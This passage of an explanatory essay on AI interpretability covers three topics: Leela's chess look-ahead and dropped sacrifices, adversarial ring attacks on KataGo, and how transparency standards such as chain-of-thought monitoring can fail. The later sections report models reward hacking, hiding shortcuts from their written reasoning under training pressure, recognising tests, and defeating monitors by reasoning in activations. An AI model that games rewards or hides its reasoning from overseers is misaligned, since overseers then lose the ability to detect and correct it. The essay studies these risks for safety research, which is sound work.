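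A claim that something is absent, such as "this system has no other goal", requires a list that leaves out nothing important, however long the list is. Researchers can test whether a list is complete without agreeing on how to count its items. They keep the listed parts, replace everything else with activations from other inputs, and measure how much of the original behaviour remains. By a similar measure, the 154 combinations that feed channel 118 are far from a complete account of how Leela Zero detects a breaker.

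Researchers could get a high score on this test and still have left out a part that matters only in rare positions they never tried. In the endgame with three regions, a player can be sure that nothing is missing, because the rules guarantee that a move in the corner can't change the value of the side. Training doesn't guarantee that the parts of a network are independent in this way.

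## Does knowing the algorithm tell us what the system will do?

Even a complete list of a network's parts might not let us predict its moves, because the parts can favour different moves and the list doesn't show which part will determine the move played. In chess, researchers who already had good evidence that Leela looks ahead have found thousands of positions where an earlier layer favours the winning move but the network plays something else. In Go, an amateur can use a simple trick to beat programs stronger than any professional.

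### Reading a move from every layer

Leela normally chooses its move from the activations of its last layer. Sandmann and colleagues used a technique called the logit lens to see what it would choose if it stopped earlier. For each of Leela's 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14, they ran the network up to that layer, set everything the later layers would add to zero, and passed the result to the part of the network that turns activations into move probabilities.

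Some versions of this technique train a small converter to translate early activations into moves. The team avoided this because such converters learn to reproduce the network's final choice, which would tend to hide disagreement between the earlier layers and the last one.

The early choices are weak but not random. In a tournament between the layers, layer 0 had a rating of 609, layer 10 had 1,082, layer 13 had 1,670 and the full network had 2,268.

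The table tracks the probability of the winning move in two mate-in-two puzzles. One solution starts with a queen capture on f1, the other with a knight sacrifice on g3.

| Layer | Queen takes f1 | Knight to g3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46% | 0.1% |
| 6 | 48% | 27% |
| 10 | 59% | 25% |
| 12 | 88% | 28% |
| 13 | 31% | 49% |
| 14 (final output) | 6% | 88% |

Leela solves the knight puzzle, but in the queen puzzle it moves the queen back to c8, which leaves it in a losing position. The last two layers lower the log odds of the queen capture by 4.8 and raise those of the knight move by 2.9.

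### Winning moves that disappear

Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 puzzles like the one with the queen, in which an earlier layer has the solution and the final output drops it. They used the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, which select positions where look-ahead should matter. To ensure that the network could handle the rest of the winning line, they also required Leela to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50 per cent once the earlier moves had been played. For comparison, Leela solved 23,601 puzzles that passed the original filters. Four other Leela networks also drop solutions.

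In 87.3 per cent of the puzzles where Leela drops the solution, the winning line involves a sacrifice, meaning the player at some point has less material, relative to the opponent, than at the start. Most of the correct first moves are checks or captures, but Leela plays a quiet move instead in 68.3 per cent of these puzzles.

However, Leela keeps most of the sacrifices its earlier layers find. In a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, the published figures imply that Leela solves about 8,860 and fails about 450 that an earlier layer had solved. Such failures occur in about one in ten puzzles whose solution involves a sacrifice and about one in 35 of the others.

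Leela's value output seems to agree with the earlier layers. In 97.0 per cent of the 8,648 puzzles, it rates the position after the correct move above the position after Leela's own choice. But the researchers had to play each move on the board to make this comparison. Given only the puzzle position, the value output usually fails to detect the win too, with an average winning chance of 21.6 per cent and a losing chance of 36.3 per cent.

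### Whether look-ahead found the solutions

An early layer can rank the right move first for a poor reason. The queen capture on f1 was already the top choice at layer 0, possibly because Leela's early layers tend to favour captures. If the dropped solutions were all right by chance in this way, they would reveal little about the look-ahead algorithm.

Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead experiments on the dropped puzzles. The results were similar to, though somewhat weaker than, those for solved puzzles. A probe predicted the third move of the winning line with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for solved puzzles.

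In the most informative test, the team cut the link in attention head L12H12 that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. They did this in 2,068 dropped puzzles where patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move was still the top choice at layer 13. The correct move stopped being the top choice in 29.9 per cent of these puzzles, compared with only 9.8 per cent when the team instead cut all 4,095 other links in the head. When they cut both the original link and a similar one in another head, the figure rose from 29.9 to 44.4 per cent.

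These results make it very likely that look-ahead contributes to many of the dropped solutions. They show that look-ahead was necessary for fewer than half of the solutions tested, although the true share may be higher because the information can take other routes through the network.

### A preference for safe play

Something between the look-ahead and the final output must favour other moves. In 63.4 per cent of the dropped puzzles, the correct move is still the top choice after the last layer's attention heads have run, and only the final step of that layer displaces it.

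To find out what changes, Sandmann and colleagues measured which features of a position each layer's choices tend to improve. They used terms from Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation, such as king safety, and calculated:

preference for c = Σ p(m) × (c after move m − c before it)

Here c is the score for one feature, and p(m) is the probability the layer gives to move m. In ordinary positions, the later layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats, and their preference for moves that create threats or expose the opponent's king declined.

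The team then tried to reverse this shift. They found the direction in the layer 13 activations that most increased Leela's preference for reducing the opponent's threats, and pushed the activations the opposite way by half their average size. Leela then solved 71.7 per cent of the dropped puzzles. They had chosen the direction and the strength of the push using other puzzles, so they hadn't tuned either to the dropped ones. Pushing in random directions worked much less well.

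In the broader set of 10,000 puzzles, the push gained 519 solutions and lost 129. It also solved 34.4 per cent of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so it must do more than preserve solutions that a layer had already found. Risky moves work more often in puzzles than in ordinary games, so a change that helps with puzzles might make Leela weaker overall. The last layer, which removes many good sacrifices, also accounts for about 600 points of Leela's rating.

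Sandmann and colleagues don't know how the network implements this preference. Stockfish's terms are substitutes for whatever Leela represents, and the team ran the steering experiments on only one network. The evidence that something like caution competes with look-ahead is good, but "safe play" describes a tendency without explaining how the network computes it.

### What tree search corrects

Leela learns to predict the choices of a tree search. When the team ran the search used in training on each dropped puzzle, it gave the correct move 93.1 per cent of its visits on average. Leela would therefore have learned to play these moves, rather than drop them, if the positions had come up in training. It probably drops them because it learned a cautious pattern of play that works in most training positions and carries over to rare ones where it fails.

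Tree search also corrects most of the errors when Leela plays as a complete program. The table shows how often the program finds the first move of a dropped solution when the search uses the final move probabilities, and how often it finds that move when the search uses those from layer 13.

| Search limit (positions) | Final probabilities | Layer 13 probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
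| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The search succeeds because the value output usually indicates a win once the first move has been played. A correct description of the network alone would therefore lead to the wrong prediction for the complete program in most of these puzzles. More search would help much less if the value output were also wrong about the later positions, as happens in Go.

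### How an amateur can beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The program could get the output of KataGo's network for any position but had no access to its weights. At first it learned to make KataGo pass too early and lose on a technicality of the computer scoring rules. This worked only when KataGo used little or no search, and the team blocked it with a simple rule about when KataGo could pass. They then trained a new attacker, which found a more serious weakness.

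*Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes how this "cyclic" attack works. The attacker builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it, and then surrounds KataGo's stones, which now form a ring. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them. It typically predicts a win with over 99 per cent confidence for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

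The attacker won all 1,000 games when KataGo played without search. It won 97.3 per cent when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, which Wang and colleagues estimate makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo used a million steps, the attacker won 82 per cent of 50 games. At ten million steps, which would take KataGo over an hour per move on good home hardware, the attacker won 72 per cent of 50 games. Chance could shift the last two figures by 10 to 12 percentage points either way, but KataGo clearly still had the weakness.

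The attacker is weak enough at Go that human amateurs beat it easily. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur on the research team, studied its games and learned to use its strategy without a computer's help. He won more than 90 per cent of his online games against a top-ranked KataGo program, and also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start.

The description "KataGo plays to win at superhuman strength" fits almost all of its games, but anyone relying on it would have predicted the wrong winner in these. David Wu, who created KataGo, told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not in the worst cases. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) notes that such positions are rare in human games but an attacker can reliably create them. The attack is a real example of the unfamiliar strategies Filan had in mind when he proposed predicting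 KataGo's response to mirror Go.

### What may go wrong inside the network

Wu has suggested an explanation. To judge whether a group is safe, a network has to combine information from all the group's stones, but each convolutional layer passes information only between nearby points. He thinks the network learns to add up liberties or eyes point by point along the group. This works for a group with ends, because the count stops there, but in a ring the count can keep going round and include the same liberties again. If a ring has three liberties and the count goes round twice, the total comes to six.

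The same error could affect how a network counts eyes. In a comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Wu pointed out that if a network carries a partial eye around a ring several times, it will count too many eyes and treat the group as unable to die.

Training would do little to correct this, because large rings whose survival is in doubt are rare, and a method that handled them correctly would probably be more complicated and use more of the network. In a comment on the blog post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu estimated that such rings occur naturally in fewer than 0.1 per cent of games. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, are extremely common, but they shouldn't cause problems because a few layers can cover the whole shape.

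Wang and colleagues found some evidence about where the error arises. They compared two positions that differed by a single stone, which determined whether the ring was complete. KataGo's activations were fairly similar up to layer 25, but a few channels in layer 26 differed sharply. KataGo's developers had trained a later version to resist the attack, and that training changed the same channels in much the same way as breaking the ring did. These channels are probably involved in the error, but the comparison doesn't show what they compute, so Wu's double-counting explanation remains a hypothesis.

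### Training against the attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began setting up a small share of its training games with the cyclic attack already under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested whether this and two other defences would also stop new attackers.

One of the other two defences was nine rounds of training in which KataGo learned to beat the latest attacker and the attacker then learned to beat the new KataGo. The other replaced the convolutional network with a transformer. The table shows how often a newly trained cyclic attacker beat each defended program.

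| Defended program | Search steps per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo from December 2023, trained on cyclic positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo from May 2024, with more of this training | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of alternating training | 65,536 | 42% |
| A new program with a transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. One attacker won 81 per cent of games against the version of KataGo from the nine rounds when it used 512 search steps, but only 4 per cent when it used 4,096. Still, Tseng and colleagues found that the successful attacks looked only slightly different to a person, who could answer them all in much the same way. The defended programs seem to have learned to handle particular rings without learning what the rings have in common.

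The transformer result is evidence against the idea that convolution alone causes the weakness, though a transformer could learn a similar faulty count. The original attacker won 2.5 per cent of its games against the transformer without further training. KataGo's move to transformers in 2026 therefore gives little reason to think the problem has gone away.

Another attack, which didn't need a ring, exploited the rule against repeating a position. KataGo gave away two stones and then needed to capture one back, but the rule made that capture illegal. This attacker won 91 per cent of its games against the December 2023 KataGo with 512 search steps. KataGo's network receives an input that marks moves the repetition rule forbids, so a list of the information available to it wouldn't have revealed this weakness either.

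### What a description needs in order to predict

These failures show that the descriptions were incomplete, but they were still useful. Researchers had already located part of Leela's look-ahead, so Sandmann and colleagues could check that it still worked in the dropped puzzles and then search for something that competed with it. That search led them to a change that recovered most of the solutions. In Go, Wu says he had seen four independently trained programs misjudge ring-shaped groups well before anyone automated the attack. He knew where to look because he had a rough idea of how these networks judge groups. Knowing only how strong they were would have given him no reason to look there.

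To predict Leela's move, we need to know the look-ahead algorithm, the preferences that compete with it, and when each one decides the move. We understand the last of these least. Jenner and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't describe the role of look-ahead in all positions without knowing how it combines with simple heuristics. Saying that Leela prefers safe moves doesn't explain why the last two layers raised the probability of the knight sacrifice on g3 but suppressed the queen capture on f1.

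The relative influence of a network's parts may also change with its input. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports that the layers with the most influence on knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, are deeper at higher skill levels, although the weights stay the same. A description of that network at one skill level might therefore give wrong predictions at another.

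An equivalent description of KataGo would cover how the network judges a group, which shapes make that method fail, and how much search it takes to detect the error. Wu's hypothesis covers part of this and makes a testable prediction. If researchers interrupt the count at one point in the ring, KataGo should suddenly evaluate the group as in danger.

The chess results also suggest scoring a description by how well it predicts Leela's failures. In the broader set of puzzles, someone who assumed that Leela always plays a solution once any layer has found it would be right about 95 per cent of the time, but would miss all of the roughly 450 failures. Someone who expected Leela to drop every sacrifice would predict about 250 of the failures, but would also raise about 2,300 false alarms. A better description should predict more of the failures, with far fewer false alarms, before anyone runs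 the network on those positions.

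## What "transparent reasoning" would have to mean for safety

People who ask for transparent reasoning in AI often want different things. Some want to follow the calculation, some want to read the system's reasons in words, and some only want to confirm its goal. AlphaGo meets parts of these standards and fails others. A good way to compare these standards is to ask what kind of dangerous system could meet each one.

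### Following the calculation by hand

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers called models interpretable without agreeing on what the word meant. One meaning he identified is simulatability, which a model has if a person can take the input and the weights and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. Lipton admitted that "reasonable" is subjective, but he thought human limits would keep the ambiguity within several orders of magnitude.

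AlphaGo's policy network is too large to qualify. It needs about 1.4 billion multiplications for one position, which would take a person 44 years at one per second without a break. The rule that the search uses to pick its next move does qualify, since anyone can work through the earlier example with moves A, B and C in a few minutes.

Lipton also described decomposability, which means that every input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation. AlphaGo's inputs meet this standard because each of its 48 grids has a plain meaning, such as where the stones lie. Its outputs also meet it, but the layers in between do not. The Sokoban network comes much closer, with labels for 75 of its 96 channels.

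Being able to simulate a model does not seem to make it decomposable if simulating it only means doing its arithmetic, though *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats any simulatable model as decomposable. Given enough time, a clerk who had never heard of Go could calculate AlphaGo's move without learning why it was good. Researchers also have no agreed way to measure simulatability, according to *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020). In that study, people answered multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, a method that would be impractical for a Go network.

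A model can do harm even when every part of it is clearly labeled. Lipton cites a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. The prediction was accurate because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. But a hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that lowered their risk. Someone reading the model might notice the problem, but only if they knew how hospitals treat patients with asthma.

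### Stating the algorithm

Filan's mechanistic transparency is a more demanding standard, under which people can state the algorithm a network runs. Lipton used the similar phrase "algorithmic transparency" for the learning procedure instead. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a single best solution, but nobody has such a guarantee for deep networks. AlphaGo's team, for example, found out only by training its value network that it would memorise the results of human games.

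*Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) uses the same phrase to mean that a person can understand how a finished model produces its output. A program that finds the most similar known case and copies its label is transparent in this sense. The two meanings are easy to confuse, but a developer could prove that training will succeed without knowing anything about what the trained system does.

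AlphaGo's tree search passes Filan's test, but its networks fail. Passing would probably take many person-years. Filan thought success could also have a downside, because someone who could write out a top Go program in readable form might have learned how to build very capable AI without deep learning. He asked anyone in that position not to build it or tell the wider world.

A system can be dangerous even when its algorithm is short and public. In the talk MIRI published, Soares said that if he had an unlimited computer and no particular goal in mind, he could write a program that powerfully reshaped the future. He would use AIXI, a one-line mathematical definition of an ideal agent that considers every computable explanation of what it observes and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Anyone who understood the definition would have good reason to worry about the program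 but couldn't work out what it would do.

### Knowing what the system knows

In informed oversight, a system proposes an action and an overseer judges it. Christiano's standard is that the overseer has to know everything the system knows that bears on whether the action is good. It does not require anyone to be able to write down the system's algorithm.

A network doesn't come with a list of its beliefs, so someone has to ascribe beliefs to it. Christiano's term for an overseer that copes with this is "ascription universal". Roughly, for every computation in some class, and for every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to that computation, the overseer's own beliefs must be at least as good. One way to write "at least as good" is:

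E[X | a, c] = E[X | a]

Here X is the answer to some question, a is the overseer's estimate of it, and c is the estimate we ascribe to the computation. E[X | a] is our own best estimate of X once we know a. The equation means that once we know a, also learning c wouldn't change our estimate.

Suppose an overseer puts the chance that a ladder will capture some stones at 70 per cent. The network has detected a distant ladder breaker, and we ascribe to it an estimate of 10 per cent. Anyone who heard both estimates and knew about the breaker would go well below 70 per cent, so the overseer fails on this question. If the overseer then examines the network, learns about the breaker and lowers its own estimate to 10 per cent, the network's estimate adds nothing and the overseer passes. A universal overseer would have to pass on every question.

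A reader of Filan's challenge, adamShimi, thought universality should capture what Filan meant by learning everything a program knows. He thought Filan should have asked what that would mean before asking whether anyone could do it. He pointed out that even with a universal overseer, someone still has to ask relevant questions. He expected a complete transcript of a Go program's knowledge to be unusable, and thought a professional player's main contribution would be knowing where to look.

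*Transparency and AGI safety* describes a broader aim, exact transparency, which would let people read all of a network's knowledge from its weights. Developers might then discover that a system for running a paperclip factory was learning about biological weapons, and discard it before it learned enough to be dangerous. According to the essay, nobody is close to this. Exact transparency may also be more than an overseer needs, since even a system that refuses to help with weapons has to know something about them. Informed oversight narrows the task to knowledge that matters for a particular action.

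Nobody has shown that any overseer meets Christiano's standard for AlphaGo, and meeting it wouldn't rule out serious mistakes. During the cyclic attack, an overseer with only KataGo's information would have rated its chance of winning just as highly. Informed oversight protects people from a system that acts on information they lack, but not from one that fails to detect that its action is harmful.

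### Reading the system's reasons

Many language models now write a long passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act or answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from several leading AI companies and institutes, argues that this gives overseers an unusual opportunity, because an automated monitor can read the reasoning and flag signs of misbehaviour. Models that exploit flaws in their training tasks have written things like "Let's hack" in their reasoning.

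Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why the text may be informative. Models often tend to reason in words even when they don't need to, and on hard enough tasks they have to. While a transformer computes one piece of text, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so the model can get a result from a late layer back to an early one only by writing something down and reading it again.

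Suppose a model has 100 layers, each of which can do one step of a calculation. If the calculation has 1,000 steps that must happen in order, the model needs at least ten passes, and the intermediate results must go through the text at least nine times. The text must therefore contain something the model uses, but people won't necessarily understand it. Models trained on human writing do tend to use words in the ordinary way.

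AlphaGo does not write out reasons for its moves. The closest equivalent is the record of visit counts and average values from its search, which does not show how the network evaluated each position.

Engineers could add a second network to put AlphaGo's judgements into words, but it might produce the invented justifications that worried Kulveit. Lipton describes a project in which one model chose actions and another turned the first model's internal state into verbal explanations. The second model learned to match human players' explanations, so its own could sound right without describing how the first model had decided.

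A dangerous system could pass a monitor by writing harmless reasoning while doing the harmful part in its activations. It could also take a dangerous action that needs little reasoning. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and warn that monitoring could create a false sense of safety, so they recommend it as an additional safety layer. Monitoring takes much less work than reverse-engineering a network, because the model has already produced the text.

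### Checking the target

By Soares's standard, developers should be able to confirm that a system's internal target matches the one they intended. AlphaGo meets this standard only in the sense that its designers chose winning as the target, because nobody has checked what its networks learned to favour. Training penalised the Sokoban network for every step, but the network could still select the longer of two routes.

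A system can also have exactly the target its developers chose and still be dangerous. Soares's example is the broom that Mickey Mouse sends to fill a cauldron in *Fantasia*. Suppose Mickey programs the broom to maximise a score that is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. Even when the broom calculates a 99.9 per cent probability that the cauldron is full, it keeps fetching water because more water can still raise that probability slightly.

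Mickey also cares about things he left out of the score, such as whether the workshop floods. Soares gives a flood a value of −10. Suppose one more bucket raises the chance of a full cauldron from 99.9 to 99.95 per cent but adds a 1 per cent chance of a flood. The broom's expected score rises by 0.0005, but the expected value by Mickey's real standards falls by 0.0995. An inspector who looked inside the broom's program would find the target Mickey wrote and might approve the program.

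### What each standard lets through

| Standard | Does AlphaGo meet it? | What it would take to find out | Dangerous system that could still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person can run it by hand | One step of the search, yes; the network, no | 44 years of arithmetic for one position | A simple rule that people apply in the wrong place |
| Each part has an explanation | Inputs, outputs and search code, yes; layers between, no | A tested label for every part | The pneumonia model |
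| People can state the algorithm | Search, yes; networks, no | Probably many person-years | AIXI with enough computing power |
| An overseer knows whatever the system knows that bears on its action | Nobody has shown this | An overseer at least as well informed as the system on every relevant question | A system that doesn't know its action is harmful |
| Written reasons are faithful and people can monitor them | It writes none, and its search record omits the network's judgement | Reading the text, plus repeated tests of whether the model uses it | A system that does the harmful reasoning in its activations |
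| People can check the target | The target of training, yes; what the networks learned to favour, no | A reliable way to find goals inside a network, which nobody has | Mickey's broom |

Some of the dangers in the last column would remain even with perfect transparency. If Mickey asks for the wrong thing, an account of the broom's reasoning won't correct his request, although a good one might help him notice the mistake. Transparency can do more about the other dangers, but only if the account covers the computation that matters, describes what actually drives the decision, takes no more effort to understand than its readers can give, and stays accurate as training continues.

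### Covering the computation that matters

An account of an AI's reasoning can be clear and correct but still leave out the part that makes an action harmful. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore proposes separate measures of legibility (whether people can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer).

A model's written reasoning doesn't need to reveal all of its computation if developers can show that the hidden part is harmless. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) applies this idea to safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Developers would have to measure which dangerous tasks a model can do without writing out its reasoning, and show that it couldn't cause a catastrophe that way. A monitor could then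 concentrate on the written reasoning, because the model would need it for any sufficiently dangerous plan.

That argument gets weaker as models do more reasoning without writing it down. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without written working. The hardest problems it solved would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the hardest solved by models tested earlier.

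Korbak and colleagues warned that new designs might let models do long chains of reasoning entirely in their activations. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that Astra uses a technique called "recurrent depth" to work outside the usual sequence of written thoughts. The Sokoban network is a small example of such a design, since it builds up a plan by repeating its layers and produces no text.

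### Testing reasons by changing them

We can test whether a stated reason matters by changing it and seeing whether the decision changes. AlphaGo's visit counts pass this test. In the earlier example, if someone changed move A's count from 60 to 5 just before the program chose, it would play B instead. Activation patching applies the same test to activations inside a network, and Korbak and colleagues suggest applying it to written reasoning.

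Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, tested 13 language models by altering the written steps of solutions to maths problems. Inserting a mathematical error reduced the accuracy of small models by 50 to 60 per cent, but affected large ones much less. Adding unnecessary steps reduced accuracy by no more than 6 per cent, even in the smallest models. The small models evidently used the content of the steps.

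The result for large models is harder to interpret. A large model may get the right answer because it noticed the error and corrected it, or because it didn't rely on the written steps. A monitor could be useful in the first case and misleading in the second. Researchers could look for a correction later in the text, but a model might correct the error without mentioning it.

Maths problems are also a limited test of honesty, because a model might depend on every line of its arithmetic to reach an answer and still leave out its motive for giving it. To test for hidden motives, researchers would have to change the suspected motive, for instance by removing a reward for cheating, and see whether the model's behaviour changed while its stated reasons stayed the same.

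### A cost the reader can afford

People's reading time limits how useful an account of an AI's reasoning can be. A person reading 250 words a minute would need two hours to read 30,000 words of reasoning, and an AI agent in heavy use could produce that much many times a day.

Developers therefore often use one AI system to monitor another, as AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains. This reduces how much people have to read, but the monitor also raises false alarms. If it wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless tasks and the system does a million tasks a day, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms daily. Korbak and colleagues point out that this may be acceptable where developers can have the model try again. It would be much less acceptable if a person had to investigate each case.

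People also need some reason to trust the monitor. Filan proposed making the explaining system transparent first, which would bring back much of the work. An easier option is to have testers try to get harmful behaviour past the monitor and measure how often they succeed. That gives the developers a failure rate for the attacks the testers thought of, but a capable system might find others.

### Staying accurate under training

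Training can make a model's account of its reasoning less accurate after people have begun to rely on it. In a small training run at Google, a penalty accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, while the share taken without mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent (described in connection with Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). The penalty was probably the cause, because in a comparable run without it the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before (Google's safety report, quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*).

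Developers can create this pressure without penalising the reasoning directly. Korbak and colleagues note that the same weights usually produce both the reasoning and the final answer, so training a model to give answers that look good may also change its reasoning. Rewarding shorter reasoning could encourage a model to skip important steps. Even using a monitor to find and fix flaws in the training tasks might, over many training runs, favour models whose reasoning reveals less.

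"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" recommends that developers measure monitorability throughout training and consider going back to an earlier version of a model if monitorability declines. But some forms of training on the written reasoning itself might make a model much safer, and the paper accepts that a small loss of monitorability could then be justified.

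### Where the comparison with AlphaGo stops

Go programs are good for testing methods of explanation, but they are much easier to oversee than language models. AlphaGo's goal extends only to the end of the game, and it can affect the world only by choosing moves. *Transparency and AGI safety* considers whether a system could cause harm even through such limited outputs, for instance by hiding the recipe for a dangerous DNA sequence in them. AlphaGo's training did not encourage this, because it rewarded only winning at Go.

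AlphaGo also has no information about the people studying it. Its input describes the board, so it can't distinguish a test position from one in a championship match, and researchers can examine its activations without worrying that this will change its behaviour. A language model's input includes instructions and documents that may reveal who is watching, so it may recognise a test. It also produces the text that its monitors read.

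In early 2026, models seemed to have little control over that text. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes tests in which researchers told models to reason under restrictions such as avoiding a particular word. GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded only 0.3 per cent of the time when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long. An earlier model, GPT-5.2, was told to avoid "XOR", noticed that it had used the word, and then used it four more times.

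By the autumn this had changed. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that GPT-6 Astra followed such instructions in 60.9 per cent of cases, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. These figures are for passages of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or parts of words), so they aren't directly comparable with the GPT-5.4 figure. In some successful simulated attacks, Astra wrote no reasoning at all.

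Following an instruction to change the text doesn't show that a model will hide its reasoning when nobody asks. Astra also did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on several broader safety tests, including one in which it had about half as many serious warnings. But developers can no longer assume that a model couldn't disguise its reasoning if it had a motive.

Models may still perform worse when they disguise their reasoning. In his review *Gemini 4 Argon*, Mowshowitz reports that Google's model reasons readably by default and can often defeat a monitor when it has a motive to, but that doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. This fits the argument that difficult reasoning has to pass through the text. How much protection this effect gives depends on whether the most harmful tasks are hard enough to require written reasoning, and that threshold rises as models learn to do more in their activations.

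AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In December 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, reported that many of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected when it warned of the problem in May.

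OpenAI is looking into ways to monitor activations as well as text. Such monitors would face the same problems researchers have had with probes on game-playing networks. A model with information about the monitor might also learn to change the activations the monitor reads, which is a problem Go programs don't pose.
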